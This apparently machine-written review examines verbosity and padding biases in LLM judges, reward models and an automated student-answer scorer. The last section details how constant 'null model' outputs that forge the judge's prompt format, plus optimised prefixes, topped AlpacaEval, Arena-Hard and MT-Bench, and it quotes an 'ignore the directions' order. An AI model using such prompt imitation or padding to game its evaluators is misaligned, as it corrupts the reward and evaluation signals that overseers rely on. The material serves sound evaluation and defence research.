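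Ye and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their judges were less stable on a second dataset, drawn from collections of human preferences, where the answers were closer in quality. But they tested verbosity only on the mathematics and science questions and used different manipulations on the second dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small quality gap from that of a different kind of bias. The full and hard sets of Li and colleagues are better evidence because both received the same padding.

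Judges can often recognise padding when asked to look for it. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 a prompt for detecting bias, and they correctly identified verbosity in 90% and 100% of the cases, respectively. But a detector that called every answer verbose would do just as well, so the result would be more informative with a false alarm rate.

### How 21 judges showed almost no verbosity bias

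The controlled pairs seem hard to square with the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues found in all 21 of their judges. The explanation starts with their formula, a Pearson correlation over the MT-Bench pairs of answers A and B:

*r* = corr(length of A − length of B, verdict)

The correlation *r* would equal the bias score *b* if verdicts were coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, the length gap were the same in every pair, there were no ties, and the longer answer came first half the time. Under those conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation would be 0.40, but it was 0.0025.

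The length gap between real answers varies, and a Pearson correlation gives the most weight to the largest gaps. In 90 of 100 invented pairs, the answers differ by 20 words, and the judge picks the longer one 63 times. In the other ten, they differ by 400 words, and the judge picks the longer one four times.

| Length gap | Pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Contribution to the correlation |
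|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 90 | 63 | 27 | 20 × (63 − 27) = +720 |
| 400 words | 10 | 4 | 6 | 400 × (4 − 6) = −800 |

The two contributions almost cancel, so the correlation is about −0.006, but the judge chose the longer answer in 67 of the 100 pairs. A few rambling answers can bring the correlation close to zero even when the judge has a steady preference for slightly longer answers.

Differences in quality can also cancel out if a judge rewards padding in some pairs and rejects longer but worse answers in others. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for either kind of cancelling to happen in 21 models. The correlations are also closer together than expected by chance. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, but all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. This may be partly because judges that usually agree will have similar correlations.

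The way the researchers combined their runs might account for more. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the researchers matched verdicts from the swapped order with length differences from the original order, the two runs would largely cancel out and hide any real preference. The formula doesn't show how Norman and colleagues handled this step, so this is only a possibility, but others could check it if the individual verdicts are released as planned.

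The judges also worked under different conditions. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. They don't claim that their results hold with reasoning switched on. Reasoning could make a difference, since GPT-4o changed when Soumik asked it to reason step by step, although a written request to reason is not the same as built-in reasoning.

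Six judges appear both in this study and in the test with planted errors. GPT-4o-mini does worst in both, with the highest correlation and the lowest length robustness, but otherwise the two rankings differ. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of only 0.0011 but changed its verdict on a third of the questions when the wrong answer got longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a correlation of 0.0067, the second highest of the six, but changed its verdict on only about an eighth.

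Norman and colleagues advise giving verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges. But the results from controlled pairs are a good reason to keep testing for it, especially in the newest judges they studied, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the three studies with controlled pairs included these judges.

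## Vague and stock elaboration in trained reward models

The controlled pairs so far tested general-purpose language models prompted to judge answers. Reward models need the same test because a policy can learn to exploit their biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or vagueness, and asked people to compare the same pairs. The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people.

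### Rewriting each answer twice

The study covers length, vagueness, list formatting, jargon and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. For length, the procedure was:

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o makes the answer longer, with the instruction to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o makes the longer version shorter, again changing nothing else.
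4. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions, and the original is discarded.

The third step is there because rewriting can change an answer's tone or wording as well as its length. If the researchers compared the longer version with the original, they could not separate these side effects from the effect of length. Two rewritten versions should have similar side effects.

For vagueness, GPT-4o first rewrote the answer to mention many aspects of the topic briefly without explaining any of them. It then revised that version to explain the most relevant aspect in more depth, at roughly the same length. In the study's example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being. Because the two answers are similar in length, length alone can't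 explain a preference for the vague one.

Neither the length pairs nor the vagueness pairs isolate their feature perfectly. The study's example of a lengthened answer adds new information, including a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. In its example of vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose. When the study tested structure, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, so formatting may explain part of their preference for vague answers.

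### What reward models and people chose

The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the answer with more of the feature, averaged over the four models.

| Feature | Reward models | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26.4 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% or less (estimate) | about 30 points or more |

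The estimate for vagueness comes from the study's averages. The gap between reward models and people averaged 20.5 points over five features, or 102.5 points in total. Length and jargon account for 53 of those points and structure for almost none, which leaves about 50 for vagueness and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe models and people as similar on sycophancy, so most of the 50 points probably come from vagueness.

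People chose the longer answer 64% of the time in AlpacaEval's natural comparisons, but they preferred the shorter answer about two times out of three when the extra length came mostly from rewriting. This suggests that people value the content that usually comes with length more than the length itself.

But the human figure is less reliable than it looks. Each pair received three votes, and 89 of the 100 length pairs had a clear winner. The longer answer won 30 of those 89, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 45%. The study's agreement score implies that all three voters chose the same answer in only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous about a quarter of the time, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. People as a group leaned towards the shorter answers, but the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence of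 which answer was better.

Agreement was much higher for vagueness, with unanimous votes in 56 of 98 pairs. The researchers cast these votes themselves because the questions were about language processing research and needed expert readers. They knew what the experiment was testing and could probably recognise a deliberately vague answer, so their votes may overstate how much other experts would dislike one.

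Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured miscalibration, their term for how often a model's choice differs from the human majority's on the same pair. For vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs, about as often as if they were unrelated to people's choices.

They gave the same pairs to three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness. This result is averaged over the three, so it can hide differences between them, like the one Soumik found between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

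### How an imbalance in the data becomes a preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up these preferences from imbalances in their training data. Each training pair has a chosen and a rejected answer, and the usual training method assumes that the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 is chosen) = σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

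Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If chosen answers tend to share a feature, the model can improve its predictions by giving higher scores to answers that have it. This works even if people chose the answers for another reason, as long as the feature and the reason tend to occur together.

Suppose the training data contain 200 pairs of answers, each with one long and one short answer. In 120 pairs, the extra text in the long answer is useful detail, and in the other 80 it is padding.

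| Extra text in the long answer | Pairs | Long answer chosen | Short answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Padding | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 |

People in this example like detail and dislike padding. A reward model that could distinguish them would learn to add ln(96/24) = 1.39 to the score for detail and subtract ln(56/24) = 0.85 for padding. A model that could detect only length would learn from the totals to add ln(120/80) = 0.41 to the score of every long answer.

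Now the second model compares a plain answer with a padded copy. The content is the same, so the scores differ only by the 0.41 bonus for length, and the padded copy scores higher every time. People chose padded answers in only 30% of the training pairs. Real reward models respond to many features at once, so padding would raise their scores less consistently.

To look for such imbalances, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. People had chosen the answer in list format 65.5% of the time when only one answer was in that format, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. So the explanation is plausible for these two features.

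The evidence that reward models learned their biases from the training data is weaker for length and vagueness. On the rewritten pairs, an answer's extra length had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices and +0.67 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as evidence that the models exaggerate small patterns in the data. But they also report that the human correlations for length and vagueness were about the same in the training sample. On average, then, people had not favoured longer answers in the data from which the models supposedly learned to favour them.

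The explanation could still be right if long answers in the training data also had more of some fault that people disliked. A model that learned to penalise the fault separately could then reward length, even though long answers did no better overall. The preference could also come from the language model the developers started with. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Other datasets do have length imbalances. Hu and colleagues examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. They also tested ten reward models on concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The answers also differed in content, so a reward model with no length bias might have ranked them the same way.

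### Training on counterexamples

If a preference comes from the training data, new data should be able to weaken it. To do this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses.

The researchers start with pairs in which neither answer shows the feature. They use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and leave the chosen answer unchanged. The reward model then trains on pairs in which a plain, good answer beats a worse answer that is also padded or vague. It isn't clear how they selected the pairs for length, because their labelling rule counts the longer answer in any pair as showing the feature.

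They trained the models further in separate runs, one on 1,000 such pairs for length and one on 1,000 for vagueness. A third run combined 500 pairs each for length, vagueness and jargon. The figures below are again the share of test pairs in which the reward models chose the longer or vaguer answer. The figures for the separate runs are calculated from the reported changes.

| Feature | Before | After separate training | After combined training |
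|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% |

The training reduced both preferences. The separate run reduced the preference for length by 0.7 to 29.7 points (95% interval), and the models still chose the longer answer more often than people did. The effect on vagueness was larger and more certain, with an interval of 16.5 to 43.2 points.

For vagueness, the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with people also fell, by 22.7 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The models became less inclined to pick longer answers, but they didn't clearly get better at picking the ones people preferred. A large improvement would have been hard to achieve because the voters disagreed so much about the length pairs.

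The training reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average scores on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better answer in a pair higher, hardly changed after the separate runs and fell by about 0.9% after the combined one. But the method can overcorrect. Reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and training against sycophancy widened the gap.

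The same risk applies to length. The study has no control in which the longer answer is better, so a model that had simply learned to dislike long answers would look improved. RewardBench offers some protection against this, but Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it measures usefulness only coarsely. They also did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether the policy would pad less.

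### Can a judge's preference be split into quality and information?

A remedy should ideally reduce the reward for padding and leave the reward for detail alone. Hu and colleagues' division of an answer's quality into desirability and information mass looks as if it could help to separate the two. For an answer *z* to an instruction *x*, as seen by a judge *e*, they assume:

*Q*(*z*|*x*) ∝ *D*(*z*|*x*) + *H*(*z*|*x*)

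*Q* is the quality the judge perceives. Desirability, *D*, is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, leaving length aside. Hu and colleagues measure information mass, *H*, as conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information the text carries given the instruction.

They tested the two parts separately on AlpacaEval, using the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. To vary desirability, they wrote instructions that changed the character of the answers but kept the entropy about the same. Two of these produced padding, one by repeating the original answer three times and the other by asking for a lengthy answer full of broad, unrelated details. Both kinds of answer lost to the originals more often than they won. The judge therefore penalised obvious repetition and off-topic filler, at least when it could compare them with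 the plain answer.

To vary information mass, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers, with no conditions on desirability. They also tested a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together. The table compares win rates against the original answers as scored by the judge and by human voters.

| Answers | Judge's win rate | Human win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
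| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% |

People preferred the detailed answers almost as strongly as the judge did. The judge was slightly more favourable than people to all three kinds of answer, including the concise ones, so these results don't show that it favours length in particular. The length-controlled win rate was much further from the human votes, because it removed the credit people gave for detail.

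These experiments show that GPT-4 could distinguish crude padding from detail, but not that splitting its preferences into information mass and desirability can do so. Information mass is measured by entropy, which doesn't capture relevance. The answers full of unrelated details had about as much entropy as the originals, so Hu and colleagues attribute their losses to low desirability. But they have no separate measure of desirability, and infer it from the instruction that produced the answer and from the win rate that desirability is supposed to explain.

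Desirability isn't independent of length in practice either. An answer repeated three times has the same information mass as the original, so on this account it loses because repetition makes it less consistent, but repetition also makes it longer. A similar problem arises in another experiment, where GPT-4 wrote answers within set word limits. Its win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, although entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues explain the fall as a loss of desirability in very long answers.

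Hu and colleagues describe one case that the split between desirability and information mass explains in the opposite way. Asked whether a tweet was offensive, a model gave a redundant answer of well over 500 words. GPT-4 preferred it to a shorter reference answer, but people preferred the shorter one. Hu and colleagues say that the excessive length raised the answer's information mass. The split can't predict whether a judge will reward a particular piece of padding, because it attributes a loss to low desirability and a win to high information mass.

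Their practical proposal, AdapAlpaca, doesn't depend on the split. It compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range, such as 400 to 600 words, so a padded answer competes with one that had about as much room for content. For the three kinds of answer in the table, the judge's win rates differed from the human ones by about one point under this method, compared with three to five points on ordinary AlpacaEval.

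### Elaboration when the judge sees one answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested unnecessary elaboration in single-answer judging, where the judge has no plain version for comparison. They had GPT-4o alter highly rated answers to 50 questions, producing several versions of each, including a wordier one and one with richer description and examples. Six judges graded each answer from 1 to 10, using a detailed rubric that emphasised correctness and relevance.

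GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 and the wordier ones 8.78. Most of the other judges also marked wordy answers down slightly. JudgeLM, an open model trained for judging, scored the two kinds of elaboration almost identically, giving 8.80 to the wordier answers and 8.82 to the richer ones.

The way Gao and colleagues selected the answers limits what these numbers can show. They kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it a score of at least 9, and otherwise sent it back to be improved. This removed the versions that elaboration had harmed most, and the improvements may have added real content. The original answers also scored so high that padding had little room to raise their scores. Elaboration might help a mediocre answer more, because a judge could mistake it for the substance the answer lacks, but the study included no mediocre answers.

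## Duplicated answers and restated questions in an automated test scorer

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, padded student answers that ranged from very weak to excellent, so most scores had room to rise. Duplicating the whole answer lowered the average score, restating the scenario left it unchanged, and adding one polite stock sentence raised it slightly.

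### Four additions to 545 student answers

The answers came from a situational judgment test, in which students say how they would handle imagined situations. In one scenario, Kendra and Alex are leading a group project. Kendra wants a strict schedule, while Alex wants the group to help divide up the tasks. Students explain how the two could have worked with the group to make a clear and realistic plan. The test has 30 questions, each aimed at one skill (collaboration in this example), and an automated scorer grades each answer from 1 to 5.

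Walsh and Ivan picked 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and spread as evenly as possible over the range of scores. They then made four new versions of every answer by adding text at the end:

- a copy of the whole answer
- a sentence naming the skill, such as "This question is designed to assess collaboration"
- a sentence restating what happened in the scenario
- the stock sentence "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner"

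| Addition | Average words | Average score | Effect size *d* | 95% interval for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | | |
| Copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.16 |
| Name of the skill | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| Restated scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| Stock sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. In these results, a *d* of 1 would be a change of a little over one point.

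The restated scenario is the clearest test of filler. It made the answers 77% longer, and the interval rules out an average gain or loss of much more than a tenth of a point. Walsh and Ivan did not test restating the question. The restated scenario is the closest of their four additions to that, but they put all their additions at the end, and a restated question usually opens an answer.

To check that the scorer responded to content, Walsh and Ivan paired the original answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the wrong question tested the same skill as the original, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one.

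### From behaviours to a score

The *Professional Skills Development Manual* (2026) from Acuity Insights, the company that makes the test, describes a scorer with two stages. In the first stage, 44 language-model judges each look for one specified behaviour or quality, which the company calls a feature. Each question uses between three and eight of these judges. A judge receives the scenario, the question and the answer, and decides whether, or how far, the answer shows its feature.

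In the second stage, a regression turns these decisions into a score. For each question, the company fitted a separate regression to answers that trained human raters had already scored, so the features that best predict those scores count most.

*Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills* (Walsh, Ivan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a first-stage prompt from a pilot on another of the company's tests. The prompt contains the scenario and questions, a description of a single feature, a list of permitted levels, and a request for a decision with reasons. One feature is how well the student considers the perspectives of the people involved.

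In its simplest form, the regression is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Each *f* is a judge's decision coded as a number, and each *w* is a weight. Suppose the question about Kendra and Alex uses three features, each rated 0, 1 or 2: involving the group (weight 0.9), handling the disagreement (0.7) and showing respect (0.4). With *w*₀ = 1, scores run from 1 to 5. A student writes, "They could have held a short meeting to agree on the tasks before fixing the dates."

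| Version | Involves the group | Handles the disagreement | Shows respect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| With a second copy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| With the scenario restated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| With the stock sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |

In this invented example, padding changes the score only if it changes a judge's decision. The regression has no input for length, and mentioning the meeting twice gets no extra credit, unlike in a factuality score that adds up an answer's claims.

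A scale with only a few levels may also help, because a slightly better impression is often not enough to move an answer up a level. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) offers some support. It used judges that check exam answers against a reference, and manipulated answers mostly scored below the originals. But the manipulations succeeded more often when the judge gave a graded score than when it gave a yes or no. Any increase in the graded score counted as a success, so some of the difference may be random variation.

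Walsh and Ivan's results fit this account for two of the additions, the name of the skill and the restated scenario, but they don't prove that the two-stage design is the reason. The first-stage judges still read the whole answer, and their decisions leave room for interpretation. Acuity Insights found that their agreement with human raters averaged 0.548 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost the same as the 0.550 between two human raters. Length could sway these decisions just as it could sway an overall grade.

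Walsh and Ivan did not report a comparison with the same language model grading the same answers directly, which would have been useful. The studies by Gao and colleagues and by Alazraki and colleagues showed that judges that grade a single answer directly often don't reward extra words either. The scorer also used models from the GPT-5 family, which may be harder to fool regardless of the scorer's design.

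### Why a second copy lowered the score

The two-stage design can explain why padding has no effect, but not why copying the answer lowered its score by 0.29 points on average. The copy contained exactly the same behaviours, so at least some of the judges must have changed their decisions.

Walsh and Ivan suggest that duplication made the answers less clear. But they designed the scorer to ignore the quality of the writing, and the average score fell by only 0.13 points when they randomly edited 30% of the characters, which left the answers barely legible. Perhaps the judges treated the copy as a sign of carelessness and graded everything else more strictly. The judges' decisions on each feature would show where the points were lost, but the study gives only the final scores.

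On a test meant to measure collaboration or empathy, a student who accidentally pastes an answer twice has shown the same skill as one who pastes it once. By that standard, the scorer was wrong to take points off for duplicated answers, although many teachers would welcome the penalty. This error is in the opposite direction from verbosity bias.

### Duplication in earlier essay scorers

Copying text used to be a good way to raise an automated score. Powers, Burstein and colleagues found in 2002 that repeating sentences or whole paragraphs could inflate scores from e-rater, an early essay-scoring program. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) duplicated whole responses and raised a transformer-based scorer's scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, or about 19% of the score range. Duplication lowered scores from Walsh and Ivan's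 scorer by about 7% of the range.

Walsh and Ivan present this as a difference between scorers with and without large language models. The distinction is blurry because GPT models are also transformers, and the title of Ravindran and Choi's paper refers to language models. How a scorer learns from human grades may matter more. A model trained to predict an essay's grade directly from its text can learn that longer essays usually get better grades, just as a reward model can learn a preference from imbalanced training pairs. The regression in Walsh and Ivan's scorer also learns from overall grades, but its inputs are the judges' decisions rather than the text.

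The two results also come from different tests, so the scorer's design is only one possible cause of the difference. A fair comparison would require running both kinds of scorer on the same answers.

### A stock sentence that counts as content

The stock sentence was the only addition that raised the average score, by 0.17 points. It would fit almost any answer and doesn't address how Kendra and Alex should plan their project, so to a reader it is filler. But the test is about what students would do, and in this sentence they state that they would be respectful and avoid confrontation. A judge can reasonably count this as evidence if a feature covers respectful conduct.

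Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that the sentence has some meaning. They included it because students often use memorised phrases like it. The scorer may have been following its rubric when it gave the higher score, so the increase is weak evidence of verbosity bias. The rubric itself may be at fault if it gives credit for claiming to be respectful as well as for proposing something respectful.

Human raters can also accept a phrase as evidence that an answer has a feature. One feature in the pilot by Walsh and colleagues was whether a student said there was too little information to make a decision. Seven answers contained the words "gather more information". GPT-4o mini found the feature in six of them, one human rater found it in four, and the other found it in all seven.

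In the test with the wrong questions, answers matched with a different question about the same skill kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum, which also suggests that general signs of a skill earn a lot of credit. Because the scorer grades each answer separately, it can't detect that a student has used the same sentence 30 times, whereas someone reading all 30 answers would soon stop learning anything from that sentence.

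The average gain was small. Random edits to 10% of the characters also raised the average, by 0.10 points, even though typos don't improve an answer. Still, a student who added the stock sentence to every answer could expect the gains to persist in the final results, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

Adding the sentence also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which means that weak answers gained more than average and strong ones gained less. A straight line fitted to the changes would show a gain of at least 0.4 points for an answer that started at 1, and roughly no gain for one that started at 5. This is partly because the lowest scores can only go up and the highest can only go down.

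Some of the narrowing could also be random variation, since Walsh and Ivan did not rescore the unchanged answers. But naming the skill barely narrowed the scores, so random variation is unlikely to be the main cause. In ordinary use, the average gain might be a little larger than 0.17, because Acuity Insights reports typical averages of 2.6 to 2.8 for test-takers, lower than the 3.11 in this sample.

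### Who ran the test, and what they did not try

Walsh and Ivan disclose that they work for the company that makes the test, which has an interest in a scorer that students can't fool. They also report the one addition that worked. But they tested only their own company's scorer, so independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment, ideally on other scorers too.

The study has no human scores for the padded answers. Human raters might also have given the stock sentence some credit, or taken points off for the copy. *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test*, a study of how people grade such tests, notes that raters may consider qualities outside their scoring guidelines. If the raters whose scores trained the regression liked polished phrases, the scorer could have learned to reward them somewhat too.

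The study also doesn't report how many scores went up or down, so the near-zero averages for the restated scenario and the named skill could come from gains and losses that cancelled out.

More importantly, Walsh and Ivan tried only one stock sentence and did not search for the padding that would work best. They recommend testing other sentences, alone and in combination. The test allows 200 words per answer and the average answer had 54, which leaves room for about a dozen sentences as long as the stock one. Students have little reason to pad their answers now, because the test is mainly meant to give them feedback. They would have more reason if a school used the scores to select or grade them.

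Irrelevant text can have a much larger effect when someone also optimises the answer against the judge. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly reworded a flawed answer, using a commercial judge's scores as feedback. Rewording alone did not reliably raise the scores. With long irrelevant suffixes added, the scores rose substantially at some lengths, although the errors remained, and fell at others. The experiment used a single answer, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

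## Constant outputs that won automatic benchmarks

Zheng, Pang and colleagues built "null models", which give the same reply to every question and so should come last on any benchmark. These models matched or beat the leading entries on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The winning outputs made the judge misread its own prompt, so the results show very little about how length affects judges' scores.

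The researchers assumed a cheater who could query the judge but couldn't see its parameters or the test questions. Their main judge was the November 2023 preview of GPT-4. The same model also wrote the reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, so any preference it had for its own writing should have lowered the null models' scores.

### Outputs that asked to win

The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of replies meant to persuade the judge and submitted them as constant outputs to AlpacaEval 2.0, but these attempts failed. The table describes four of the replies.

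| Content of the constant output | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| An order to ignore the directions and name a particular winner | 0.0% |
| A checklist with ticks for accuracy and relevance, and a request for a high rating | 0.6% |
| A claim to follow the judge's guidelines closely | 0.1% |
| A claim that evaluators usually recognise such answers as good | 0.2% |

Each comparison paired a real answer with a text containing only self-praise or orders, and the judge almost always chose the real answer. Self-praise did slightly better in the study by Alazraki and colleagues, but there it accompanied a real answer, which the judge graded without comparing it to another.

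Three attack methods from earlier research also failed when Zheng, Pang and colleagues adapted them to constant outputs. None had a win rate above 0.6%. One of them searched automatically for words that would sway the judge, so automatic search was not enough by itself.

### Outputs that imitated the judge's prompt

In AlpacaEval 2.0's judge prompt, only headings and punctuation separate the question, the two labelled answers and the judge's task. If an answer contains similar headings and punctuation, the judge may mistake part of the answer for the prompt itself.

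The successful outputs exploited this by presenting the judge with a forged question that asked for no output, together with blank answers, so that the judge would grade against the forged question instead of the real one.

AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, so the trick had to work from both positions. According to Zheng, Pang and colleagues, it worked differently in each:

- When the null output came second, the judge took both answers to be blank. It then tended to pick the first one listed, which carried the null model's label.
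- When the null output came first, the judge took the reference answer to be a reply to the forged question. A full answer to a request for nothing looked like a failure to follow instructions.

AlpacaEval gives each model half a win when their answers are identical, according to a copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The rule did not help here because the outputs were different, even though the judge treated them as identical.

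The other two benchmarks use different prompts, so the researchers wrote a separate imitation for each. On MT-Bench, where the judge grades a single answer, the imitation made a blank answer look like the right response to a request to print nothing. Arena-Hard-Auto allows ties and tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the others. Writing an answer first should make the judge less likely to lose track of the question, but the imitation worked there too.

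This account of the judge's mistake is partly an inference, because the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge returns only a label, with no written explanation of how it interpreted the prompt. The best evidence comes from two simpler versions of the output that left out parts of the imitation.

| Imitation of the prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least complete | 16.9% | 5.8% |
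| More complete | 38.8% | 18.3% |
| Full | 76.8% | 59.5% |

None of the three versions answers any question, yet the raw win rate rose tenfold as the imitation became more complete. The judge most likely treated the output as part of its prompt.

### Scores on the three benchmarks

The researchers wrote the full version by hand, then ran an automated search for characters to put in front of it. The search used the judge's responses to questions from a different public dataset, so a cheat would not have needed AlpacaEval's own questions, although those are public too.

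The table compares both versions with the leading entries from before October 2024. AlpacaEval had separate leaders for verified and community entries. The MT-Bench scores for the null models cover only the first turn.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | | |
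| Null model, hand-written | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, optimised | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The optimised output took first place on AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking and on MT-Bench. It was level with the leader on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the 95% intervals were about 82% to 85% for the null model and 81% to 85% for the leader.

Anyone reading through the submissions, or a program counting distinct outputs, would notice 805 identical replies. But Zheng, Pang and colleagues also attached their text to genuine answers by GPT-3.5, which would make every reply in a submission different. After optimisation, this combination won more than 90% of comparisons decided by open-source judges. Contributors had some opportunity to enter such a submission, because AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* page asked them to run the judge on their own outputs and send in the results.

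### Judges that the hand-written version did not fool

The hand-written output scored well with GPT-4 as the judge but had little effect on four open-source judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with genuine answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

| Judge | Null model, hand-written | Null model, optimised for this judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | 48.1% |
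| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | 30.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 99.9% | 57.8% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% | 43.9% |

Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama judges resisted the hand-written version because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. If so, better models could be easier to cheat, but the results from the two Llama judges are mixed. The larger one responded more to the imitation in one of the two answer orders, but it gave the null output a lower overall win rate. The researchers also designed the text for GPT-4, so it would probably have worked best on GPT-4 anyway.

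Optimisation removed the difference between the judges, although the comparison with GPT-4 isn't quite fair because the search against the Llama judges ran for more than twenty times as many steps. That may be why it ended with higher win rates.

The optimised text was specific to its judge. The version optimised for GPT-4 saw its length-controlled win rate fall from 86.5% to 0.4% when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The hand-written version did better with GPT-3.5, but its win rate was still only 13.5%. Benchmark designers could therefore make this cheating harder by using several judges, or by not announcing which one they use. Someone who could query all the judges might still find a text that worked on each, but the study did not try this.

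A judge's agreement with people did not show whether it could resist an optimised output. On AlpacaEval's human judgments, Llama 3 70B agreed with the majority 68.8% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4 (69.2%). Those judgments compare ordinary answers, so a judge can do well on them without being able to recognise a forged prompt.

### Defences that failed, and one that worked too well

The researchers first tested whether keeping a benchmark's exact prompt secret and publishing only paraphrases would protect it. They had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's prompt in four ways, optimised their output on these versions, and then tested it on the original prompt with Llama 3 8B as the judge. Its win rate was 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when optimised on the original prompt.

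This was a weak form of the defence, because the paraphrases changed the sentences but kept the headings, the order of the parts and the format of the labelled answers, all of which the output imitated. A secret layout, or boundary markers that change at random with every comparison, would be harder to forge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues did not test either.

The second defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

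PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter used GPT-2 to compute perplexity over windows of 32 tokens, so that a short strange passage would not disappear in a long average. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value they found in GPT-4's reference answers, to avoid rejecting any of those.

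The hand-written output stayed below the threshold and kept its full win rate. It consists mostly of ordinary English and formatting, which GPT-2 predicts fairly well. The optimised version contains strings that look random, so a filter might catch it more easily, but the study gives no filtered win rate for it.

The study's appendix covers two more defences against the hand-written output. One adds a sentence to the judge's prompt telling it to prioritise the first instruction. The other, SmoothLLM, randomly alters characters in the text, which can disrupt an imitation that depends on exact formatting.

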